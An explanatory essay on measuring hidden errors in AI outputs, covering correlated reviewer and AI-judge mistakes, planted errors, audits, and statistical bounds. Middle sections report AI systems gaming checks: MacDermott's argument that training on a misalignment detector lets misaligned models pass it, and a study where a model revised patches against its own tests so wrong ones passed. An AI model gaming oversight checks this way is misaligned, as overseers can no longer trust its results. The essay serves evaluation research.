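Adding reviewers helps less if they all have the same blind spots. The classic evidence comes from *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority vote of the programs' outputs. Voting makes failures very rare if the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before all 27 ran on the same million inputs. On 1,255 of those inputs, at least two versions failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates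 that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases.

Some pairs of versions failed together much more often than the average suggests. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, they would have been expected to fail together less than once in the whole experiment. The researchers did not think an unclear specification had caused the students' shared mistakes. In one such mistake, students forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

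About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that programmers may make many similar mistakes, or that shared mistakes may be more likely to survive debugging and testing. If the second explanation is right, a second opinion is least independent on the errors that remain after review.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The study used 23 models, several coding tools and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Twenty-one of the programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 pairs they form, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

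Using different vendors and languages didn't remove the problem. Most of the failures came from one geometry calculation, finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of all failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting is good at correcting one program's unusual mistakes but can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes.

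AI models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When a model graded others using its own answers as the key, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the wrong answers they shared as correct.

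*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between different kinds of AI judge. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a decision model, and the correlation remained when the researchers used each vendor's higher-tier model. The cause may be shared training, judges reading the scoring rules too literally, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct scores, but the data can't separate these explanations.

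Correlated AI reviewers can make overlap estimates misleading. If two similar models each find 197 errors and share 190, AB/C gives a total of 204, which seems to prove that they have found nearly everything, even if both have missed many of the same errors. Pairing a person with a model may work better, but the developer has to check that they miss different errors.

Planted errors make that check possible. Suppose a person catches 60 of 200 planted errors and a model catches 100. If they worked independently, about 30 errors would be on both lists. If 50 errors are on both, the covariance is positive and the developer should multiply AB/C by 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.7. The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Kim and colleagues recommend the same general approach, calibrating each pairing of a model and an AI judge on questions with known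 answers.

### Making planted errors resemble the ones that survive

Briand and colleagues cite a 1987 argument by John Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which would make estimates of the number of natural defects too low.

McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe than natural bugs from ChatGPT that reviewers had caught. But the comparison left out every natural bug that reviewers had missed, so it doesn't show whether the inserted bugs were harder to catch than those. The researchers also say that inserted bugs are quite different from the errors that models naturally make.

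*Will It Break in Production* (De Rosa and Liguori, April 2026) gives some reason to doubt that an AI model can pick out errors that would survive review. De Rosa and Liguori collected more than 4,000 faults from Python projects and sorted them by whether people had found them before or after release. They then gave 505 other faults to several models and asked which had survived until after release. The table also includes a random forest, a standard statistical method, which used measurements such as the age and size of the code.

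| | Surviving faults labelled as survivors | Other faults labelled as survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 95% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 38% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 41% |
| Random forest | 90% | 70% |

Claude's figures leave out 89 faults for which it gave no answer. Gemini labelled almost every fault a survivor, and GPT-4.1 gave that label more often to faults that hadn't survived than to those that had. The random forest did better, but it wrongly labelled 70% of the faults that hadn't survived as survivors. Its predictions depended largely on the history and size of the code, and older methods and larger classes were more likely to contain survivors.

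These language models are older than today's best, and they were given only the faulty code. Whether a fault survives until release also depends on the project's tests and on how people use the software. A reviewer's verdict on a chatbot's answer depends much more on the answer itself, so a model might predict that verdict better. Still, a developer that can test a planted error on reviewers shouldn't rely on a model's assessment that the error is realistic.

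Errors that a model made without being asked to are better candidates for planting. McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to hard programming problems and ran tests to find the ones that failed. With enough samples, they could collect wrong programs that reviewers struggled to tell from right ones in twenty minutes without running them. A developer can do the same for any task with known answers. It can also plant errors that reviewers missed but later checks found, such as those a critic found in ChatGPT answers rated "flawless", though these will over-represent the kinds of error a critic can find.

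If the developer selects errors because some reviewers missed them, it has to measure the catch rate with other reviewers. It should also avoid training reviewers on the kind of planted errors it uses to test them. CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on inserted bugs, did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

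The planted errors don't need to be in the same proportions as the real ones. If nᵢ is the number of real errors of type i that reviewers find and dᵢ is their catch rate on planted errors of that type, the estimate is

N = sum over types of nᵢ ÷ dᵢ

Each planted error then has to resemble only the real errors of its own type, which is much easier than matching the whole unknown mix. If reviewers find no real errors of a type, that type adds nothing to the sum, but the catch rate for planted errors still limits how common it can be. For example, if reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of that type, the outputs they reviewed probably contain fewer than 30 real ones. The developer has no such limit for a type that nobody has thought to plant.

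## Auditing accepted outputs with a check that training never used

Planted errors show how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. To find other kinds, a developer can take a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted and examine it with a stronger check that was never used to train or select the model. The sample has to be random, unlike the "flawless" ChatGPT answers that the AI critic chose for a second look.

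### What 300 outputs can show

In the example with eighty easy errors and twenty hard ones, about 1.3% of accepted outputs are wrong after three rounds of selective removal. A developer who audits 300 accepted outputs with a perfect check will find about four errors on average.

The exact 95% interval for four errors in 300 outputs runs from about 0.4% to 3.4%, or 4 to 34 hidden errors per thousand outputs. An audit would have a 2.5% chance of finding four or more errors at the lower rate, and a 2.5% chance of finding four or fewer at the upper rate. The interval is wide, but it is enough to reject the Goel-Okumoto curve's forecast that only about one error was left.

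To get a narrower range, such as measuring a rate of 1.3% to within a fifth of its value, the developer would have to audit about 7,100 outputs. OpenAI's reviewers typically spent fifty minutes on a piece of code. At that pace, the audit would take roughly 5,900 hours, compared with 250 hours for 300 outputs.

If the developer finds no errors in n outputs, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ n. The same rule applies to hours without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 trials with no failures.

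A clean audit provides little evidence about rare errors. Kaur compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it hardly helps distinguish them.

### Correcting for an imperfect check

A real check misses some errors and raises some false alarms. If its catch rate and false alarm rate are known, then

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

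If the check raises no false alarms and catches 80% of errors, finding four errors in 300 outputs gives an estimated error rate of 1.7% instead of 1.3%, and the interval becomes 0.5% to 4.2%. If the audit finds no errors, the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or 1.25% instead of 1%. These figures treat the 80% as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If the check wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs, it will flag about six outputs in 300, and about half of those flags will be false. But six outputs are few enough for several experts to examine each one thoroughly.

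The catch rate must apply to errors that reviewers accepted, which are mostly hard to catch. If a second reviewer with the same abilities as the first audited the 300 outputs, they would find no errors about two times in three. The developer would then conclude from the rule of three that the error rate is below 1%, when it is 1.3%. Auditing more outputs would make this worse, because the limit would keep falling whenever the reviewer found nothing.

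### Choosing the check

The options for this check differ in cost, in which outputs they can cover, and in which errors they are likely to miss that the original reviewers also missed.

| Check | Cost | Coverage | Likely shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without a time limit | High for every output | Most tasks | Errors that the whole field would miss |
| Tasks with known answers | High to prepare, low to reuse | Tasks like those in the set | Mistakes in the answer key |
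| Running code on longer test suites | Low | Mostly code | Misunderstandings of what the code should do |
| Formal proof | High without AI help | Mathematics and precisely specified code | A wrong or incomplete specification |
| Later outcomes in use | Low, but slow | Real use | Errors that users don't notice either |
| AI reviewers | Low | Most tasks | Errors that sound right to people and models |

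The best measurements come from programming, because several groups have re-examined AI-written code that had already passed its tests. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model proposes a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark accepts it if it passes certain tests.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

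That figure includes a correction for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. This assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the formula above would turn 34% into 41%.

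Half is still too high as an estimate of errors, because maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code. The models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer normally would.

#### Longer test suites

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark. They had an AI model produce subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. In one task, a program had to send a password to another program as text. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other types of password to text. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and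 classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

Strengthening a task's tests cost about $5. However, in the first version, the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference solution, so a correct patch written differently could fail. The researchers corrected these tests by hand. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to 15%.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that programmers changed when they fixed the original problem. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the projects' existing tests, and 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then generated tests to find patches that behaved differently from the reference solution, and inspected 77 of those patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

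Wang and colleagues estimate from this that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that such an estimate depends on how well the 77 represent the rest. The estimate also counts none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. A developer should therefore record undecided cases separately and calculate the rate both ways.

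| Check on patches that had passed | Patches | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests from UTBoost, an earlier method | 11,041 | 1% |
| All existing developer tests | 877 | 8% |
| Extra tests from SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 20% |
| Project maintainers | 265 | About half, after correction |

The 1% and 20% figures come from the same patches. A developer who had used only UTBoost would have concluded that the benchmark's verdicts were almost always right.

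#### Known answers and formal proof

Tasks with known answers avoid these problems only if the answers and the marking are right. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34% of the public tasks. Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions, and others were so weak that incomplete solutions passed. An answer key with close to that many faults can't measure an error rate of 1.3% unless someone investigates the disagreements and checks some of the passes.

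Formal proof offers much stronger evidence where it applies. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. Claude attacked the program with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code. It found a crash in a part that the proofs didn't cover, and a memory error in the Lean software that every Lean program relies on.

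Proof checkers can also occasionally be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company got Lean to display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. The flaw was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, outside Lean's core proof checker. The function's compiled version could give a different result from its logical definition. The proof exploited this mismatch through an optional shortcut that trusts compiled code. Listing the proof's assumptions would have revealed that it used the shortcut. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within five days.

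A more common danger is proving the wrong property. Computer Things, a newsletter on programming, gives the example of a "provably correct" function called inc, short for increment, that subtracts one. A proof that it turns whole numbers into whole numbers would still be valid. Most of a chatbot's answers have no precise specification to check them against.

#### Later outcomes and AI reviewers

People find some errors only when they act on an output. De Rosa and Liguori's 2026 collection of Python faults included many that people found only after release. Such findings reflect real use and require little of the developer, but they can take years. The memory error in Lean affected every version of Lean 4 up to the time of the test, although people had been using the software throughout. A month without reported errors after a model's release therefore shouldn't count as passing an audit.

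AI reviewers are fast and cheap enough to check thousands of outputs, but they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote makes the accepted answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, the set of science questions mentioned earlier.

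In OpenAI's benchmark audit, engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a researcher working with AI agents judged 200 broken. The gap was widest for weak tests, which let wrong answers pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. AI reviewers are therefore better suited to pointing experts towards suspicious outputs than to setting the final error rate, unless the developer has measured what share of accepted errors the AI reviewers catch.

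### Training on a check and validating with it

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) argues that training on a check destroys most of its value, whereas using it to accept or reject finished models does not. Developers with a good check will still be tempted to train on it. The essay is about detecting misaligned models, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, but the argument applies to hidden errors too.

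MacDermott imagines that only 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, each remaining model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Now suppose the developer rewards models for passing during training, and a small change lets a misaligned model pass the test. Almost every model will then pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. MacDermott concedes that this estimate is a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50% figure follows from the assumptions.

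Iyengar's formula for choosing among N candidates shows why the number of attempts doesn't affect the 50%. If a is the chance that a candidate is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then

chance of ending up with a right candidate = (a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of passing candidates that are right, which stays the same as N grows, while the second is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which rises. In MacDermott's example, a is 0.09 and s is 0.18. After ten attempts there is an 86% chance that some model has passed, but a model that passes is still only 50% likely to be aligned. The formula is different if the developer takes the highest-scoring candidate instead of any that passes. With many candidates, the result then depends on how reliable the check is at the highest scores, where it may be more or less reliable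 than average.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that accepted outputs are wrong more often when the model has revised them using the results of the check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches and tests for judging them. Of the 229 patches that passed these tests at the first attempt, 50 (22%) were wrong according to hidden tests. The model then used the test results to revise the patches that had failed. Another 22 patches passed, and 14 of them (64%) were wrong.

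This fits MacDermott's argument but doesn't prove it. The revised patches were for problems the model had already failed, which were probably harder, and 22 is a small sample. The model was also revising its answers without further training. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the tests' contents and most other details, 8 of the 14 revised patches that passed were still wrong.

### When training on the check is worth it

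*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, objects that training on a check can also make more models good in the first place. What matters after testing is the product of two things:

odds that a passing model is good = odds before testing × (pass rate of good models ÷ pass rate of bad models)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is good are 1 to 9 before testing. Good models pass the check 9 times as often as bad ones, so a model that passes has even odds of being good. Suppose training on the check made it useless, so that this ratio of pass rates fell to 1, but also raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%. A passing model would then be 60% likely to be good, up from 50%.

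The reply is right that neither policy always produces the better model. For hidden errors, the result depends on how much the training transfers, since training on an expert's findings might also fix errors that the expert would have missed. But a developer who trains on its only good check can't tell whether the share of good models rose to 60% or stayed at 10%, because nearly all models pass that check in both cases. To measure the improvement, the developer needs a second check that training didn't use.

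### How repeated selection uses up a check

Choosing among finished models is safer than training on the check, but it still has a drawback. Suppose a developer trains several models that all have a hidden error rate of 1.3%, audits 300 outputs from each with a perfect check, and picks the one with the fewest errors.

| Models audited | Errors found in the best one, on average | Chance that the best one has none | Correct 95% limit after no errors |
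|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 17% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 0.4 | 60% | 2.3% |

The chosen model is no better than the others, but with fifty candidates the developer will probably see a clean audit and, by the rule of three, put the error rate below 1%. To allow for the number of models N, the limit after a clean audit should be

ln(20N) ÷ n

For one model this is the usual 3 ÷ n. It grows slowly with the number of attempts, and fifty attempts only slightly more than double it. Auditing a fresh sample from the chosen model removes the bias and would again find about four errors.

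A second kind of loss comes from not knowing how good the training methods are. MacDermott treats the 10% as known and every attempt as independent. According to the reply, attempts by the same people with similar methods have much in common, so each failure is a reason to trust the next model less. Suppose the methods are equally likely to produce good models 20% of the time or never. The average is still 10%, and the test is unchanged.

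| First model to pass | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50% |
| 5th | 38% |
| 10th | 21% |
| 20th | 4% |

A developer that first passes a test on the twentieth attempt has most likely passed because of an error in the test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern when they had models write programs until one passed a set of tests. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, and the programs that eventually passed for those problems were more often wrong. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

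The loss is even greater if the developer sees which outputs failed and changes the next model in response, which is a slow form of training on the check by hand. Statisticians have studied the milder problem of testing many ideas on one fixed set of data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a method that compares each result with the reserved data and, if they agree, reveals only that they do. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad ideas this method can handle grows only with the square of the amount of reserved data, so doubling the data allows about four times as many.

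Limiting what people learn from an audit, or drawing new outputs for each one, protects against results that fit one sample by luck. Neither helps if the check always misses a certain kind of error, because models with that kind of error will keep passing on new samples.

### Keeping a check independent

Keeping the audit results secret from the training team isn't enough to make a check independent. Wu and colleagues point out that a hidden test may still share a model's misunderstanding of the task if the same model wrote it, and that the model may have seen even a good test in its original training data. They recommend recording where each test came from, who saw it and its results, and when. For a developer auditing hidden errors, this suggests several rules:

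- People outside the training team should run the audit. The training team can learn whether a model passed, but shouldn't see individual outputs or findings while the check is still in use.
- The developer should decide in advance how many models it will audit and what counts as a pass. To support a 1% limit after choosing among ten models, it needs about 530 clean outputs instead of 300.
- It should draw the sample after training has finished, from new conversations, and take only one output from each.
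- It should keep a separate check for the model it finally chooses and use it once. If that model fails, the developer should count the failure as evidence against the next one too.
- It should measure the check's catch rate again after major changes to the model, using planted errors that reviewers tend to accept.

If an auditor finds an error too dangerous to leave in place, such as a lethal dose, the developer should fix it, even though that means training on the check's findings. The developer then needs a new sample and preferably a different kind of check for that type of error.

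A developer should replace a check once its tasks have become public, once anyone has trained on its findings, or when its catch rate drops. A rapid rise in scores is also a reason to examine the check closely. Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark after auditing it. A retired check can still be useful as training data once its replacement is ready.

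## Bounding the chance of meeting an error type not yet seen

An audit of a few hundred outputs will usually miss an error type that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate the chance that the next output contains an error of a type nobody has seen, rather than the number of unseen types. That number is very hard to estimate, and it gives types that users will hardly ever meet as much weight as common ones.

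Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend the same change for ordinary software. They point out that ten defects behind an obscure configuration menu threaten fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen. The probability still does not distinguish a crash from a cosmetic glitch, so a developer should estimate it separately for serious errors.

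### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this probability while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. It uses the number of types seen exactly once, known as *singletons*. If a sample of n observations contains f₁ singletons, then

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ f₁ ÷ n

The reason is that an observation whose type appears nowhere else in the record would have surprised someone who had seen all the others. Such observations make up f₁ ÷ n of the record.

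The algebra gives the same answer. If type i occurs in a share pᵢ of outputs, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n outputs is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

expected f₁ ÷ n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the chance that type i is missing from n − 1 outputs and then appears in the next one. On average, the estimate therefore equals the chance of meeting a new type after n − 1 outputs, which is slightly higher than the chance after n. The formula doesn't require the number of types or any assumption about how common they are. If the outputs are a random sample of real use, it doesn't require a separate operational profile either.

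Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs and find 40 errors, with no more than one in each output.

| Error type | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Invented court case | 14 |
| Wrong tax threshold | 9 |
| Wrong drug dose | 7 |
| Miscalculated total | 4 |
| Misquoted contract | 2 |
| Wrong filing deadline | 1 |
| Reversed court ruling | 1 |
| Invented clinical trial | 1 |
| Real case that doesn't support the claim | 1 |

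Four of the 40 errors are singletons, so the chance that the next error is of a new type is about 4 ÷ 40, or 10%. The chance that the next output contains an error of a new type is about 4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4%, because the 960 correct outputs count as observations too. Merging the four singletons into broader types would reduce both estimates to zero.

The margin of error is wide when there are few singletons. If f₂ is the number of types seen twice, the standard error is roughly

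√(f₁(1 − f₁ ÷ n) + 2f₂) ÷ n

In this example it is about 0.24 percentage points, so a rough 95% upper limit is 0.8%, twice the estimate. With no singletons the estimate is zero, which is too confident. A developer who has found no errors at all should use the rule of three instead.

### What it has done in software testing

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. He treated each path through the program's code as a type. In one test on an image-processing library, the fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours. It found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had been taken by only one input. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, which at the fuzzer's speed meant an expected wait of a minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of such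 paths had fallen to 95, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes.

Between the 12-hour and 24-hour marks, the estimated rate of discovery fell to about a ninth of its earlier value. The time since the last discovery also fell, from about 18 minutes to 31 seconds, so a tester who looked only at that time would have been misled into thinking that discoveries were speeding up.

None of the inputs crashed the program. Any crash would have been something new, so Böhme also used the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

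His results also show why a count is harder to estimate. After six hours of testing another program, libxml2, he estimated that the fuzzer had found 57.3% of the paths it could ever reach, which implies a total of about 8,850. After 800 hours, it had found 10,846. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes further tests of how accurate such estimates are.

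### An upper bound only on average

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the estimate used for fuzzers to beta tests with people. They treat each report as a random draw from the user population, so f₁ ÷ n estimates the chance that a user meets a defect that testing missed. They call it a conservative upper bound because some singletons are fairly common defects that happened to appear only once.

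They tested the estimate on an invented population of 20 equally common bugs. With 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance of meeting an unseen bug averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples, so a developer who used it as an upper limit would have been wrong nearly half the time.

As the derivation above shows, the estimate's only built-in safety margin is the small difference made by one observation. The true chance of meeting a new bug is 0.95²⁴, or 29.2%, after 24 observations and 0.95²⁵, or 27.7%, after 25. A limit based on the standard error and meant to hold about 95% of the time would be around 54%.

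With 100 observations, the estimate covered the true chance in 89% of samples, but in about the same share of samples all 20 bugs had already appeared, so the true chance was zero and any estimate would have covered it. In the rest, at least one bug was missing, so the true chance was at least 5%. Covering that would have taken at least five singletons, and the average sample had fewer than one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas do call the estimate noisy and suggest that developers also bound its sampling error.

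They also require a record of how many users encountered each defect. Public bug archives don't provide this, because most people don't report the bugs they encounter, and most bugs are listed only once, regardless of how many people they affected. Conversations that users flag have a similar weakness. Automatic crash reports avoid this problem in ordinary software, but a chatbot's wrong answer, such as an incorrect dose, doesn't trigger one.

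### Errors that never enter the tally

Reviewers can count an error only if they notice it. If they notice errors of type i with probability dᵢ, f₁ ÷ n estimates the chance that they will *notice* a new type of error in the next output. Users may meet new types much more often.

A developer who knows the catch rates can correct for this by counting each singleton as 1 ÷ dᵢ:

chance of an error of an unrecorded type ≈ (1 ÷ n) × sum over singletons of 1 ÷ dᵢ

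Suppose planted errors show that reviewers catch 80% of errors like the first three singletons in the table but only 10% of cases that don't support the claim. The corrected estimate is (3 ÷ 0.8 + 1 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1,000, or about 1.4%, compared with 0.4% before correction. Nearly three quarters of the corrected estimate comes from the one case that didn't support the claim. If reviewers had missed that error, as they usually would, the corrected estimate would have been just under 0.4%.

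No correction works for an error type with a catch rate of zero, because it never produces a singleton. Fuzzing has the same limit. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme notes that a fuzzer may trigger an attack that gives someone unauthorised privileges without any tool recognising it. Fuzzing's guarantee covers only the kinds of failure the checking software can recognise.

### Each round changes what is being sampled

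The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each type's chance of appearing stays the same as the sample grows. Many fuzzers deliberately break this assumption by keeping inputs that reached new code and altering them to make new ones, which changes the chance of finding each type. Böhme calls this *adaptive bias*.

This bias can cause large forecasting errors early on. Ten minutes into the test of the image library, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Forecasts made after an hour or more were within about one percentage point. Böhme argues that the bias shrinks over time because discoveries slow down and the fuzzer's behaviour changes less.

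Reviewers introduce adaptive bias when they look for more errors near the ones they have just found. Ecologists have the same problem when they search around a spot where they found a rare species. They correct for it by weighting each observation by one divided by its chance of selection, so that the observations most likely to be selected count least. Böhme suggests developing similar corrections for fuzzing and comparing forecasts with results while testing continues. A developer can do both if it logs why each output was chosen for review.

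Retraining is a bigger problem because it changes the model as well as the sample. Training can replace an error already seen with a new one, whereas a fuzzer's choices don't add bugs to the program it tests. There is also less reason to expect the bias to shrink, since a late round of training could change the model as much as an early one.

Pooling the records of several versions can hide a new version's higher chance of producing an unseen error type. Suppose reviewers checked 10,000 outputs from earlier versions and found five singletons (error types seen exactly once). They then check 500 outputs from the new version and find three more errors, each of a different new type. The pooled estimate is 8 ÷ 10,500, or 0.08%. The estimate from the new version alone is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%, nearly eight times as high. The second estimate is less precise, but it describes the model that users will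 get.

Repairs can also expose errors that the model previously had no chance to make. For example, an AI agent might open the wrong file in 10% of its tasks and never reach the calculation that should follow. After training fixes the first mistake, wrong calculations could appear in up to 10% of tasks, even if the Good-Turing estimate had been 0.4%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their bound covers defects hidden behind other defects, because no more users can reach the second defect than reach the first. But their bound covers only the software in its current state, before anyone repairs the first defect.

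### A worst-case bound from the number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, give a bound that requires only the number of faults at the start, N, and the exposure since then, T. They assume that each fault causes failures at a constant rate, that testers notice every failure, and that programmers remove each fault after the first failure it causes.

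A fault with failure rate λ survives for a time T with probability e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the program's failure rate at that point is

λe^(−λT)

A fault with a high rate has almost certainly gone by then, and a fault with a very low rate hardly matters. The worst case is in between. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = 1 ÷ T, where the contribution is 1 ÷ (eT). No fault can contribute more than this on average, so for N faults

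expected failure rate ≤ N ÷ (eT)

If a program started with 100 faults and has run for 10,000 hours, its expected failure rate is at most 0.0037 per hour, or one failure every 272 hours. For a language model, T can be the number of reviewed outputs. The terms then nearly match those in the Good-Turing sum, but the bound replaces each one with its maximum.

The bound is usually pessimistic because it assumes that every fault has the worst possible failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound is about four times too high if the faults' rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude.

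They compared the bound with several sets of failure data. In a laboratory experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the bound's minimum. The only one that fell far short was caused by a faulty correction. For a telephone exchange, they assumed 50% more faults than people had found. The exchange's reliability was sometimes more than ten times better than the bound, and its worse results seemed to follow installation at new sites, where customers used it differently. Early in another data set, failures sometimes happened more often than the bound allowed.

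A correction that introduces a new fault matters less in the long run, because that fault's contribution is also at most 1 ÷ (eT′), where T′ is the exposure since the correction. This is less reassuring for AI training, because if the latest training round could have created any of the remaining error types, only outputs reviewed since that round count towards T.

### The same bound when reviewers miss errors

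Bishop and Bloomfield's paper doesn't include a catch rate, but their argument extends to one. Suppose reviewers notice each failure with probability d, independently of the others. They notice failures from a given fault at a rate of dλ, so the fault survives with probability e^(−dλT), but users still meet it at rate λ. Its expected contribution is now

λe^(−dλT)

This is highest when λ = 1 ÷ (dT), where it equals 1 ÷ (edT). For N faults,

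expected failure rate ≤ N ÷ (edT)

The original paper covers a closely related case, in which programmers need to see several failures before they can diagnose a fault. The bound then rises in proportion to that number. Likewise, if reviewers notice one failure in ten, an average of ten occur for each one they catch, so the bound is ten times as high.

The table shows the bound for 100 error types and 10,000 reviewed outputs, assuming that training removes a type as soon as reviewers catch it.

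| Catch rate | Upper bound on the expected error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37% |
| 10% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | None below 100% |

As d approaches zero, the bound grows without limit and no longer rules anything out.

When catch rates differ, each type contributes up to 1 ÷ (edᵢT), so the types that reviewers catch least often add the most to the bound. With 80 types that reviewers catch 80% of the time and 20 that they catch 10% of the time, the bound is 1.1%, and the 20 types account for two thirds of it. Using the average catch rate of 66% for every type would give a bound about half as large. Adding one type with a catch rate of 0.1% would raise the bound to 4.8%.

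### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

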